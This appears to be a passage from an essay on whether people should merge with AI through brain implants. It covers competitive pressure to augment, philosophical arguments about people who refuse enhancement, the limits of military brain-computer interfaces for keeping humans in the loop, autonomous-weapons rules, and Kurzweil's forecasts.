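Suppose two accountants, Ruth and Omar, compete for the same clients. Getting an implant would mean a loss of 2 for either of them, counting money, pain and risk. If only one of them got it, that person would gain an advantage worth 3 and the other would lose 3.

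| | Omar stays as he is | Omar augments |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth stays as she is | Both get 0 | Ruth gets −3, Omar gets 1 |
| Ruth augments | Ruth gets 1, Omar gets −3 | Both get −2 |

If Omar doesn't augment, Ruth gets 1 by augmenting and 0 by not augmenting. If he does, she gets −2 by augmenting and −3 by not augmenting. She does better by augmenting either way, and so does he. So both have the operation, neither gains a client, and each ends up 2 worse off than if the device didn't exist. A promise to abstain wouldn't help unless they could enforce it, because each would gain 1 by breaking it.

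Suppose the implant also has a benefit of 4 that doesn't depend on anyone else, such as remembering every book its owner has read. A person who augments alone now gets 5, and if both augment, each gets 2. The pressure to augment is the same as before, but now both end up better off.

With these numbers, both accountants augment as long as the independent benefit is above −1, but they end up better off only if it is above 2. If it is between −1 and 2, both buy the device and regret it. Ruth and Omar would even buy an implant that gave them a mild permanent headache, as long as the harm from the headache was less than 1. Strong sales would therefore be weak evidence that an implant was good for the people buying it.

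The pressure to augment remains in the happier version. If Omar refuses while Ruth augments, he still loses 3. Suppose he dreads the operation so much that he would lose an extra 4 by having it. He would end up at −2 with the implant and −3 without it, so he has the operation, although he would have been at 0 in a world without implants.

### Is intelligence worth having if everyone has it?

The outcome of the race therefore depends largely on that independent benefit. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, argue that it is substantial for most mental abilities. A good memory or a creative mind is worth having even if everyone else has one. Cleverer people may also solve problems for the rest of society, which could benefit even someone who refuses. If Ruth used her new abilities to find a treatment for Omar's arthritis, and he valued it at 4, he would end up at 1 without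 surgery.

Bostrom and Sandberg acknowledge that competition could pressure people to augment. Passengers might prefer an airline whose pilots take drugs to stay alert, and eventually people who declined such drugs might be unable to get certain jobs. The two compare this with literacy. Governments make children learn to read, employers shut out adults who can't, and reading changes how the brain processes language, yet hardly anyone objects. They add that as enhancements become normal and affordable, the public may lose sympathy for people who refuse them, just as it has little sympathy for people who deliberately avoid an education.

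Literacy is a good example of pressure that leaves people better off, but no company can withdraw it, as it could an AI link.

The comparison also assumes that the augmented person is still worth employing. Once the AI does the job better alone than with a person's help, as in chess, an employer has no reason to prefer Ruth to Omar.

### Students, employers and a survey

Students' use of prescription stimulants such as Ritalin is a small example of people augmenting themselves to compete. McCabe and colleagues analysed a 2001 survey of almost 11,000 students at 119 American colleges and found that about 4% had taken such drugs without a medical reason in the past year. The rate ranged from zero at some colleges to 25% at others, and it was higher where admission was more competitive. This fits the idea that competition drives use, although selective colleges differ from others in many ways.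 Competition need not push everyone into using them, however, since about 96% of the students had abstained.

The drugs may not give much of an advantage. In a 2023 experiment, Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy people stimulants or a placebo and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack. People on the drugs worked harder but less well. If that holds for revision too, some students are paying for an advantage that doesn't exist, but the belief that rivals are getting ahead is enough to make people compete.

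Employers have moved faster with AI. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, told his staff that he expected all of them to use AI, and that teams asking for more people would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work. That August, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said he had fired engineers who, without good reason, hadn't tried the AI coding tools he had told them to adopt. Meta told employees that from 2026 it would count what they achieved with AI in their performance reviews.

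These are technology companies with an interest in looking modern, so they don't represent employers in general. But they show how quickly an optional tool can become a condition of keeping a job, since ChatGPT was less than three years old when Armstrong made his remark. An engineer can stop using the tool after work, however, and doesn't need surgery when she changes jobs, as she might with a brain implant.

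In a November 2021 Pew Research Center survey, published in March 2022, 78% of Americans said they would not want a brain chip that let them process information faster and more accurately. Only 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56% thought it would be bad. The survey is now a historical baseline, because it predates ChatGPT and Neuralink's first patient. It also asked people what they wanted, not what they would do once their colleagues had the chip, and some who said no might still get one to keep up.

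### Last year's brain

In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow points out that someone can sensibly be willing to take an enhancement if it is available, yet prefer that it not be available at all. Giving individuals a free choice about the enhancement deprives them of the choice to live in a world without it. Sparrow thinks people have to decide together which choice matters more, and that a majority might be justified in banning some enhancements.

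Ruth and Omar at least end up equal to each other. Sparrow worries about people who have the operation and are then overtaken by everyone younger. He assumes that enhancements improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so that a device looks clunky after five years and embarrassing after ten, and that many people can't upgrade. Surgery may scar or remove tissue that the next device needs. The brain may have to learn to use an implant in early childhood, which is why doctors try to give deaf infants cochlear implants as soon as possible. And some people will be able to afford the best device only once.

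Under those conditions, a person's peak relative to others, which now lasts perhaps 20 or 30 years, might shrink to two or three years in their early twenties. People would have to work furiously during that time and then spend decades falling behind, even if they had never cared about beating anyone and only wanted a better memory. Some would be worse off than if they had never augmented. Sparrow imagines someone who never learned to read because an implant connected them directly to the internet, and who can no longer buy batteries for it after the manufacturer goes out of business.

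In *Yesterday's Child* (2019), Sparrow extends the argument to gene editing, which a person can undergo only as an embryo. If the technology keeps improving, children conceived in 2035 will have better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, and children conceived in 2040 will have better ones still. Sparrow considers the objection that people become outdated anyway as they age. He replies that everyone ages slowly and in much the same way, and that workers can retrain when their skills are out of date, but nobody can be conceived again five years later.

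Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, accepts that this is a real problem and that Sparrow was right to raise it, but he doesn't think it settles the case against enhancement. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* points out that the argument rests on speculation about rapid progress. Sparrow himself says much the same, and thinks that if improvements took decades, people might accept being overtaken as they now accept growing old.

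The argument is weaker against an AI link than against edited genes, because most of the intelligence would be in software outside the skull, which a company can replace overnight without replacing the electrodes. If people can't use much more bandwidth than they already have, as the evidence on the speed of thought suggests, a ten-year-old implant might be nearly as useful as a new one. Ruth would then fall behind because she couldn't afford a subscription to the best model, not because she was born too early. Governments could help with that, since they know how to redistribute money.

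### What the winners might lose

In Sparrow's scenario, the people who lose out keep their minds but fall behind others. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) considers a competition in which the winners lose whatever made winning worthwhile.

He imagines uploaded minds that can buy abilities from specialists. One mind hires a module to do its arithmetic because the module does it better. Later it hires another to put its thoughts into words, and finally a "certified" executive module to make its personal decisions. Minds that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, so the others gradually displace them. The result might be a rich and technically brilliant society with nobody conscious in it. In a milder version, the workers are conscious but have given up love, jokes and music for non-stop drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure."

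Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome. He challenges the assumption that evolution will keep producing things people value because it has done so until now. Minds like ours may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, and other designs may outcompete them once engineers can copy and recombine the parts of a mind.

A person with an AI link could hand things over to the AI in the same order as an upload. Each step would make sense to her because the AI would do the job better, and a competitor who had already taken that step would be catching up with her. Even an AI that always obeyed her could leave her with very little to do.

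Bostrom also distinguishes absolute from relative loss, as Kulveit and colleagues do. People who keep the old way of life might die out, or they might survive indefinitely while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. In the second case, they could live quite well but would have less and less influence outside their own community.

### Cows and post-persons

Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, is much blunter about people who decline. In Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*, he guesses that people who refuse implants will be "some sort of subspecies," as cows are now. Boran, in *Where man and machine will meet*, quotes him asking why augmented humans should listen to ordinary ones at all. Warwick has had an implant himself. In 2002, surgeons put an array of 100 electrodes into a nerve in his forearm. He used it to move a robot hand across the Atlantic, and he could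 feel a pulse whenever his wife, who had a simpler implant, moved her hand.

In *Transhumanism*, Warwick (2016) says he would be happy with the situation as long as he was one of the augmented, and that people who want to remain human "may not be so happy." But the augmented might lose the individuality that unaugmented people would keep, because their brains would probably be connected to a network. Warwick asks whether it is acceptable for them to give that up and become "mere nodes on an intelligent machine network."

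Warwick expected people who refused to augment to fall behind, partly because they wouldn't be able to communicate with superintelligent machines. This reason now looks weak, because anyone with a phone can talk to a capable AI in plain language. Kurzweil makes the more modest claim that technical progress will become too fast for unenhanced intelligence to follow. But people can benefit from progress they can't follow, as most patients do with medicine.

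The philosopher Nicholas Agar sees the threat to people who refuse enhancement as a reason to avoid its radical forms. In *Humanity's End*, he warns that radically enhancing some people but not others could lead to tyranny. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepts some moderate enhancement, which takes people to about the limits of current human ability, but rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond those limits. He would object to a drug that let people run a marathon in fifteen minutes or an implant that made them think a thousand times faster. The AI layer that Musk describes would clearly be radical.

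Agar worries mainly about the moral status of people who refuse. Most people would rescue a human from a burning building before a cat, and many accept medical experiments on animals that they would never accept on people. Agar thinks that radically enhanced people might become "post-persons" with a higher moral status than ordinary humans, just as humans now have a higher moral status than cats. Post-persons might then be justified in sacrificing ordinary people for sufficiently important ends. He doesn't treat this as certain, but the way humans treat animals gives reason to worry.

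A reviewer of *Truly Human Enhancement* replied that beings with superior moral insight might agree with the philosopher Peter Singer that humans badly underrate animals, and so might treat ordinary people better than people treat cats. *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?* makes a related objection to Agar, arguing that harm to the unenhanced is a reason to prevent enhancement only if the harm is morally wrong, and that morally better people would be unlikely to do wrong.

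Both replies work only if the enhancement improves people's morals, and nobody expects a faster link to a computer to do that. People can also be seriously harmed without anyone doing wrong. Ruth could put Omar out of business simply by doing better work, without cheating or despising him. For the argument about control, this ordinary kind of loss is the more likely danger, and it doesn't depend on any theory about post-persons.

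Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, suggests a way round Agar's objections. People could enhance themselves moderately, wait until the new abilities were normal, and then do it again, perhaps over generations. Their descendants would end up far beyond anyone alive now without anyone making a sudden leap. This might spare the people who take each step from losing touch with their former selves, but a family that declined every step would end up just as far behind. The plan also requires everyone to go slowly, and the accountants show how tempting it would be to go faster. Someone who wants to merge because superintelligence may arrive within years can't wait generations.

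### Protecting people who decline

In 2006, Wisconsin made it illegal to require anyone to have a microchip implanted, and several other American states have passed similar laws. Such a law would stop Ruth's employer from requiring her to get an implant, but the employer could still give the promotion to someone who has one.

A stronger law could forbid employers to consider augmentation, as American law has forbidden them to use genetic information since 2008. The ban on considering augmentation would be harder to enforce. An employer rarely learns anything about a worker's genes from her work, but a useful implant improves her results. A manager who promotes whoever gets the most done could therefore favor augmented workers without knowing who they are.

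Money could help more, and a guaranteed income for refusers is affordable when augmentation makes society richer. In the accountants' game with the independent benefit of 4, Ruth augments and gets 5 while Omar refuses and gets −3. If the government takes 3 from her and gives it to him, she still has 2 and he is back at 0, where he would have been without implants. If he dreads the operation, he can now refuse without losing by it. The income is difficult to fund when the implant is purely positional and only changes who wins, because Ruth then gains only 1 while Omar loses 3, and she can't compensate him out of her gain.

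Bostrom points out that a state that guaranteed every upload an income would soon go bankrupt, because uploads could multiply so quickly. People with implants reproduce at the usual speed, so a government considering help for accountants needn't worry about this. It should worry that a guaranteed income would replace lost earnings but not lost influence.

Free implants for everyone would protect people who want one but can't afford it. Bostrom and Sandberg mention public libraries and basic education as precedents. Sparrow objects that the state would have to replace the whole population's enhancements every few years to keep them close to the best available. Free implants could also make matters worse for people who refuse them, since more of their competitors would have one and employers would have less sympathy for anyone who didn't.

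Limits on augmentation in particular fields work best where people compete mainly for rank. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that whether something is cheating depends on the rules of the game, and picking up the ball is allowed in handball but not in soccer. Banning implants from an exam that only ranks candidates for a fixed number of places would do little harm. A ban in operating theatres would do more, because patients benefit when their surgeons see better. Sparrow notes that implants need licensed surgeons to install and maintain them, which would give governments a convenient way to enforce such limits.

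Bostrom proposes taxing the kinds of mind that threaten to crowd out what people value and subsidising the others. He thinks this could work in the long run only if the whole world did it, because a country that gave up efficiency for a good life would lose ground to one that didn't. The fear of falling behind is especially acute between rival armed forces. Bostrom concedes that a world order strong enough to enforce the policy might become a permanent tyranny.

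Over decades, though, competition between countries looks less ruthless than that. French law has guaranteed workers five weeks of paid holiday since 1982, while American law guarantees none, and France has survived. The Amish give up much more, including cars and mains electricity, yet their population doubles about every 20 years. They depend on land, on customers who aren't Amish, and on a government willing to exempt them from Social Security and let their children leave school early. Their example shows that people who refuse a technology can flourish, but not that they can share in control, because the Amish have almost no influence over what technology the rest of America builds.

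### Choosing under pressure

Nobody threatens Ruth in any version of the game. She weighs the decision, signs the consent form and could walk out of the clinic. If refusing would mean a somewhat smaller income, most people would call her choice free, just as they would if she moved to a city she disliked for a better job. If refusing would mean never working again, her consent shows only that she preferred surgery to losing her livelihood. A guaranteed income or a protected profession would therefore make the choice freer even for people who still chose the implant, because they could have afforded to refuse.

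Pressure at the start can also lead to more freedom later. Many children would skip school if they could, and most adults are glad that somebody made them learn to read. An advocate of merging could hope that people pressured to augment would be similarly grateful. But Ruth's gratitude would be weaker evidence that the pressure had been good for her, because an AI that had been advising her for ten years might have helped to produce it. She would also find it harder to reverse her decision than to quit a job, because removing an implant may take another operation.

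Advocates say merging would let people's goals keep affecting what happens. In the race for a purely positional implant, Ruth and Omar both want to stay at 0 and both end up at −2, so the result reflects neither of their goals. An enforced agreement could keep them both at 0, and they wouldn't need implants to make one. If the implant has benefits that don't depend on beating anyone, most people may be glad the race took place. Those who aren't will have only as much control as protective laws and incomes give them, and they will have a better chance of securing these protections while unaugmented people are still the majority.

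## Do armed forces need neural interfaces to keep people in the loop?

Generals have less freedom than accountants to wait and see whether brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) are any good, because an army that falls behind an augmented rival may lose a war, while an accountant loses clients. The merger argument is also unusually concrete for generals. If drones, missiles and cyberattacks act faster than people can, commanders must either hand decisions to machines or speed people up, and a BCI looks like a way to do the second.

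A person is in the loop if the machine can't act until that person approves. Someone who only supervises can stop the machine, but it will act unless they do. Suppose a missile is heading for a ship and the officer on duty freezes. The ship's interceptor will launch if she is only supervising it, but not if she is in the loop.

Navies adopted one way of dealing with machine speed, supervising automatic weapons, well before anyone offered armed forces a neural interface. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, can find, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. The crew makes the important decision when it turns on that mode, perhaps hours before anything appears on the radar.

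### The case for speeding people up

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, has funded brain interfaces for decades. Its *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) quotes Al Emondi, who ran the agency's main programme on nonsurgical interfaces. He expected AI, uncrewed vehicles and cyber operations to produce conflicts too fast for people to manage "with current technology alone." He said a wearable interface could let commanders "remain meaningfully involved."

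*Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels, 2020), a study for the RAND Corporation, goes further and says that if AI makes war too fast for human decision-making, a BCI may be "the only way" to keep people effectively engaged. The study notes that some Chinese scholars call this threshold a "battlefield singularity" and some Americans call it "hyperwar."

Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, introduced Western readers to the Chinese phrase in 2017. She later described Chinese military researchers' interest in combining human and machine intelligence, partly through brain interfaces. In *Neurotechnology and international security*, Kosal and Putney (2023) compared the United States and China and judged that China would probably adopt BCIs earlier, although it had started its national brain project later and with less money. Their forecast doesn't show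 that China has a working military BCI. Binnendijk and colleagues found Chinese employers and the Chinese military using devices that monitor workers' brain activity for signs of stress or strong emotion, but such devices are far less advanced than an interface that helps commanders think.

The argument also applies to fewer decisions than it seems to. A ship's crew must respond to a missile ten seconds away before it hits, but there is usually no such deadline for striking a building on a target list. If officers have only seconds to check the building, that is often because someone chose to run the campaign at that pace. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this concern about verifying targets at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. An army could fix much of the problem by slowing down. It would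 lose some targets that move, but that is less serious than a ship failing to respond to a missile.

### What the programmes promised

Emondi's programme, Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3), began in 2018 on the premise that healthy soldiers won't, and shouldn't, have brain surgery to do their jobs. According to DARPA's *Nonsurgical Neural Interfaces Could Significantly Expand Use of Neurotechnology* (2018), the biggest obstacle was physics, because signals scatter and weaken as they pass through skin, skull and brain tissue. Six teams tried different ways round this. Carnegie Mellon's planned to use ultrasound to guide light into and out of the brain. Battelle's planned to deliver tiny particles to the neurons without surgery. The particles would turn the neurons' electrical signals into magnetic ones that a device outside the head could read.

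DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* required each device to read from and write to 16 channels in 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue within 50 milliseconds. That volume is a cube about 2.5 millimetres on a side, or very roughly one part in 80,000 of a human brain, though users could combine several devices. The target was extremely ambitious for a non-surgical device, but tiny compared with what merging with an AI would involve.

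DARPA wanted N3 to end within four years with a person using a two-way system for a military task, such as working with drones or defending a network. Krishnan Thyagarajan, one of the funded researchers, called this "an aggressive timeline" in IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program*. Battelle's *Magnetism Plays Key Roles in DARPA Research* (2021) shows that the work was still laboratory research more than three years in. DARPA now lists N3 as complete. The teams may well have learned a lot about ultrasound and magnetism, but DARPA's summary of the programme lists targets without results and doesn't report a headset that keeps commanders in the loop.

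In July 2018, Binnendijk and colleagues at RAND looked at the subject from the user's side by running a one-day game with military officers and technical experts. Players received poker chips, each standing for an imagined BCI ability such as steering drones by thought, sending thoughts to other soldiers or sharpening concentration. They worked through two missions in a city: clearing a building, and surviving an ambush with a casualty to evacuate. For each kind of task, they could play a chip or rely on ordinary methods. Two RAND analysts then played the enemy and looked for ways to exploit the players' choices.

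Players used every ability at least a few times. They most liked help with decisions, direct control of machines, and better physical performance, including sharper senses. They thought brain-to-brain communication might change combat the most, but that it also carried the greatest risks. But many of the experienced soldiers insisted that the shooter inside the building would still be a human with a rifle, because the job needed judgment and someone who could be held accountable.

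The game is decent evidence that soldiers could find uses for these devices if they worked, since infantry are a sceptical audience. But it provides little evidence about whether the devices would help people keep up with machines, because the organisers assumed the devices worked and clearing a building doesn't require soldiers to act faster than software. When the second mission introduced automated enemy weapons, the players themselves wondered whether a BCI could overcome the time a human needs to decide.

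Emanuel, Walper and colleagues wrote *Cyborg Soldier 2050* for the US Army in 2019, with a disclaimer that their findings were not official policy. They judged four technologies "technically feasible by 2050 or earlier": enhanced eyes, enhanced hearing, programmed control of muscles, and a two-way data link to the brain (reported in Task & Purpose, *The Army wants to stick cyborg implants into soldiers by 2050*). They predicted that the link would allow "read/write capability between humans and machines" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2019). They also expected augmented people to spread through the armed forces and the public after 2050, causing "imbalances, inequalities, and inequities" in law and security (quoted in Futurism).

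The British Ministry of Defence and the German armed forces' planning office published *Human Augmentation* in 2021. It treats the person as a military "platform" that planners can upgrade, like a ship or an aircraft. It mainly argues that future wars will be won by whoever best combines people and machines, rather than whoever has the most advanced technology, and that augmentation is what joins the two. The claim is plausible for armies in general, but good screens and training also join people to machines. Like *Cyborg Soldier 2050*, the report studied possibilities and committed nobody to building a device.

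Not much has left the laboratory since. Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer for the UN's disarmament research institute, found that military uses were still at a very early stage and behind civilian ones. They considered control of uncrewed vehicles among the most likely uses. Interest continues. Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed cyborg enhancements alongside exoskeletons and genetic engineering, and INSS's *Moving at WARP Speed Toward Developing the Cyborg Soldier* describes sensors on a soldier's body that would automatically trigger drug doses. Such a system is close to what Clynes and Kline meant by a cyborg in 1960, and it doesn't involve merging with an AI.

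Meanwhile, the Pentagon is hurrying to expand its use of AI and drones. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). That September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by October 2027, to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. The command's first milestones, listed in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), include new careers in robotics, talks with Congress about legal powers, and the nomination of a commander by 7 January, but none concerns a neural interface.

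### Ten seconds

Suppose a ship's radar picks up a fast object, and the officer on duty takes 10 seconds to respond. She needs 1 second to notice it, 5 to understand what it is, 3.5 to decide whether to fire and 0.5 to press the button. A BCI that perfectly read her intention to press, with no delay, would save at most 0.5 seconds, or 5%. If an enemy machine could run the same engagement in 0.1 seconds, the BCI would reduce her response time from 100 times the machine's to 95 times.

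Anyone who wants a BCI to keep her in the loop therefore has to say what it would do for the other 9.5 seconds.

| Step | Time | What a BCI might do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the object | 1 s | Detect her brain's reaction before she reports it | Shown in tests |
| Understand it | 5 s | Send information straight to her brain | Only very simple signals |
| Decide | 3.5 s | Keep her alert | Inconsistent |
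| Press the button | 0.5 s | Read her intention to press | Shown in paralysed patients |

The most interesting military result concerns the first step, noticing. In 2012, DARPA reported tests of a system that watched for threats with cameras and software. The cameras and software alone raised 810 false alarms an hour. When a person in an EEG cap looked at the candidate images, and the system used the brain's response to seeing something important, false alarms fell to 5 an hour. The system recognised 91% of the targets. Linking a brain to a machine gave a real benefit, although image-recognition software has improved so much since then that a person might add less today. Even if the cap cut the time for noticing to zero, and another device did the same for pressing the button, the officer would still need 8.5 seconds for the rest.

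She would gain most from help with understanding what she sees, but the evidence that a neural interface could provide it is thin. Binnendijk and colleagues describe an experiment that gave a person with an implant navigation information from a simulated aircraft by stimulating the brain. In another, two people sent signals over the internet to the brain of a third, and together they played a game like Tetris. Both are remarkable, but neither comes close to conveying to an officer that the object on her radar is an airliner off course. Better software could help her sooner. If an AI program compared the object's path with every scheduled flight and put the answer on her screen, it might cut the time she needs to understand what she sees from 5 seconds to 1. That would save 40% of the total time, eight times as much as a perfect reading of her finger movement.

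Nobody has shown that a device can speed up the decision itself. Electrical stimulation through the scalp might keep a tired officer attentive, but studies of healthy people have had inconsistent results. She could save the 3.5 seconds by accepting whatever the AI recommended, but she would then be skipping the thinking she was there to do.

Soldiers might still want BCIs for other work. Binnendijk and colleagues point out that someone who steers a drone by thought has both hands free to carry a rifle. A medic or a mechanic might also find free hands useful. That is a good reason to build BCIs, but it is separate from keeping people in the loop.

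### A minute to decide

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's radar and software track and classify incoming objects, and soldiers either approve the launch or let the system fire by itself. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet also failed to answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The soldiers believed they were under attack and fired.

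The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British board of inquiry. That is six times as long as the officer has in the example, so slow physical reactions did not cause the mistake. The board also judged that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A device that made the crew act faster would have left even less time for that to happen.

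Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained the operators to trust the software. The result was what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports without checking it properly. An operator who does this is formally in the loop, but their approval means very little.

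A defender of military BCIs could fairly reply that Iraq was firing missiles, and that a crew that waits to be sure may not survive. They could also fairly say that the Patriot crew lacked information that a better link might have given them. The board of inquiry found that the battery was missing some of its communications equipment, so the crew didn't have a full picture of the airspace. But this was ordinary equipment, and with it the crew would not have needed an implant.

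Human judgment also fails when no automation is involved. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan, still argues for keeping human judgment. The sensible comparison is between a person with time and information, a person without them, and a machine. A BCI at machine speed would give us a person without time or information, while letting us claim that the person had both.

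Binnendijk and colleagues write that even if a brain-computer interface let people decide fast enough to matter, it is "not clear" that the decision would leave room for reasonable moral judgment. Mantellassi and Madziwa worry that a smoother link between brain and machine would leave people less time to think and give the algorithm more influence. Biased writing assistants have already had that kind of influence over people who felt they were in control.

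### Jamming, orders and blame

A neural interface would also give the enemy something new to attack. A BCI has to pick up very weak electrical signals, and the analysts who played the enemy in RAND's game pointed out that an opponent might jam them. They noted that even Russia's small front-line units have jamming equipment. A shielded helmet could help, but it would be heavier and might block the soldier's view.

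Hacking would be worse than jamming. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warns that attackers could expose brain data or interfere with a device. Mantellassi and Madziwa cite research suggesting that false signals might make a BCI cause movements its user did not intend. They dislike the term "brain hacking" because the attacker breaks into a connected device, much as they would any other computer.

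Armies already face similar risks, because an enemy can jam a drone's radio link or break into a headquarters network. RAND recommends the usual precautions of keeping spare radios and making sure soldiers can still read a map. Those would work for a BCI that only steers drones, but less well for one meant to keep a person in charge of an AI. If everything that person knows about the battle comes through the link, whoever corrupts the link can fool both the AI and the person meant to check it.

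Soldiers are less free than office workers to refuse a BCI. The accountants felt pressure from competition, but nobody could order them to have surgery. Soldiers must obey lawful orders, which already include orders to be vaccinated. Even a soldier with a formal right to refuse a BCI might lose a promotion or a place in an elite unit for doing so. Binnendijk and colleagues quote ethicists who consider even non-invasive brain stimulation inappropriate for the military at present, because soldiers have limited freedom to refuse and nobody knows the long-term risks. They suggest letting soldiers take objections to someone outside the chain of command.

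Emondi imagined soldiers putting his headset on before a mission, like protective gear, and taking it off afterwards. That would avoid some of the problems with an implant, which a soldier can't simply take off and a veteran may have for life, with the government responsible for any harm it does. But while a soldier was wearing the headset, a commander could still read fatigue or fear from it. Mantellassi and Madziwa also mention the more speculative possibility of commanders using a device to influence soldiers' emotions and behaviour.

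Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) could also make it harder to decide whom to blame when a soldier kills the wrong person. Modern armed forces already spread such decisions over many people, so investigators sometimes find an error but no one guilty of it. A soldier with a BCI might be unable to tell the machine's contribution from their own thoughts. Soldiers also have a legal duty to refuse unlawful orders, and it is unclear how they would refuse an order that felt like their own idea.

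A BCI could help investigators by logging what the AI sent, when it arrived and how the soldier's brain responded, which is more than they get from a frightened witness. The log might show that the soldier saw a warning, but a court would need only the timing of events to judge whether the soldier had a fair chance to think about it. A simpler rule would hold the commander responsible for sending a person into an engagement that moves too fast for anyone to exercise judgment.

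### What the rules require

US policy does not require a person in the loop for every shot. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't define "appropriate." American diplomats told other governments in 2018 that the phrase refers to human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't have to mean manual control. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some weapons from that review, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

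A Phalanx crew can therefore comply with the policy without a neural interface, by using good judgment before they turn the switch. But people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would make much of this policy law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The bill would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. In the same text, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It assigned testing them to an office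 whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

Governments have argued about autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The United States voted in favour, but in November 2025 it joined Russia in opposing another resolution, which passed in committee by 156 to 5. Many states want a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war or that operate without adequate human judgment and control, and regulate the rest. The limits under discussion include what kinds of target a weapon may attack, how large an area it may search and how long it may run.

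Those limits put the human decision before the fight, when a commander may have hours to think, and they would apply to weapons that exist now. But they can't cover everything. A commander who allows a weapon to attack only tanks, in one valley, for one hour, may still not foresee the farmer who drives a tractor into it, and an enemy may ignore the limits altogether. A neural interface wouldn't make the enemy comply. A supervisor needs a clear picture to spot the tractor, and a weapon that waits for her answer to keep it from being attacked. A treaty that only required a human signal before every shot would be worse than these limits, because armies could satisfy it with a BCI that sent the signal in milliseconds, before the soldier had time to find out what she was shooting at.

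## Is merging inevitable, or a defence that people must choose?

Governments that negotiate over autonomous weapons assume they can choose how far to take a technology. Many advocates of merging doubt that anyone has this choice about AI, and some doubt that merging is a choice either. The slogan "we must merge with AI" is ambiguous on this point, because "must" can express a prediction, as in "everyone must die", or an instruction, as in "you must pay your tax by January", which only makes sense if people could fail to pay.

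### Kurzweil's prediction

Kurzweil mostly uses "must" to mean that merging is inevitable. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that information technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. He saw this as a continuation of biological evolution, with merging as the next stage. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*, largely keeps his earlier dates. He expects AI to reach human level by 2029, tiny robots to link the cortex to computers during the 2030s, and human intelligence to have grown about a millionfold by 2045.

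Danger plays little part in Kurzweil's argument for merging. When he joined Subsense in September 2026, he said that "the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers," Oreskovic reported. He also said that the smartphone slows people's access to AI and that he wanted to merge it with the brain. These would be reasons to merge even if AI were perfectly safe. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil also expected AI to reflect human values because it would be inside people's bodies and brains and so part of them. Musk later said something similar about his third layer. Both arguments have the same gap, because putting a machine inside someone doesn't give it that person's goals.

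Kurzweil deserves credit for predicting human-level AI by 2029. He has done so since the 1990s, when many experts thought the date absurd, and it no longer looks absurd. His forecasts about the brain have done worse. *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007) reports that he expected cell-sized robots in the bloodstream to be enhancing people's brains in "a couple of decades." Those two decades are nearly over, but Subsense (2026) describes its own work as preclinical, including experiments on mice, and the cap it showed at Kurzweil's event was a non-working mock-up.

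One reason for the difference is that brain devices improve more slowly than computer chips. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two. Over 20 years, the number of neurons would grow about 7-fold and the number of transistors about 1,000-fold. Newer probes may have quickened the pace, but engineers can test a new chip in weeks, while a surgeon has to follow a patient with an implant for years. Kurzweil could therefore be right about AI but decades too early about merging, in which case merging might come too late to keep people in control.

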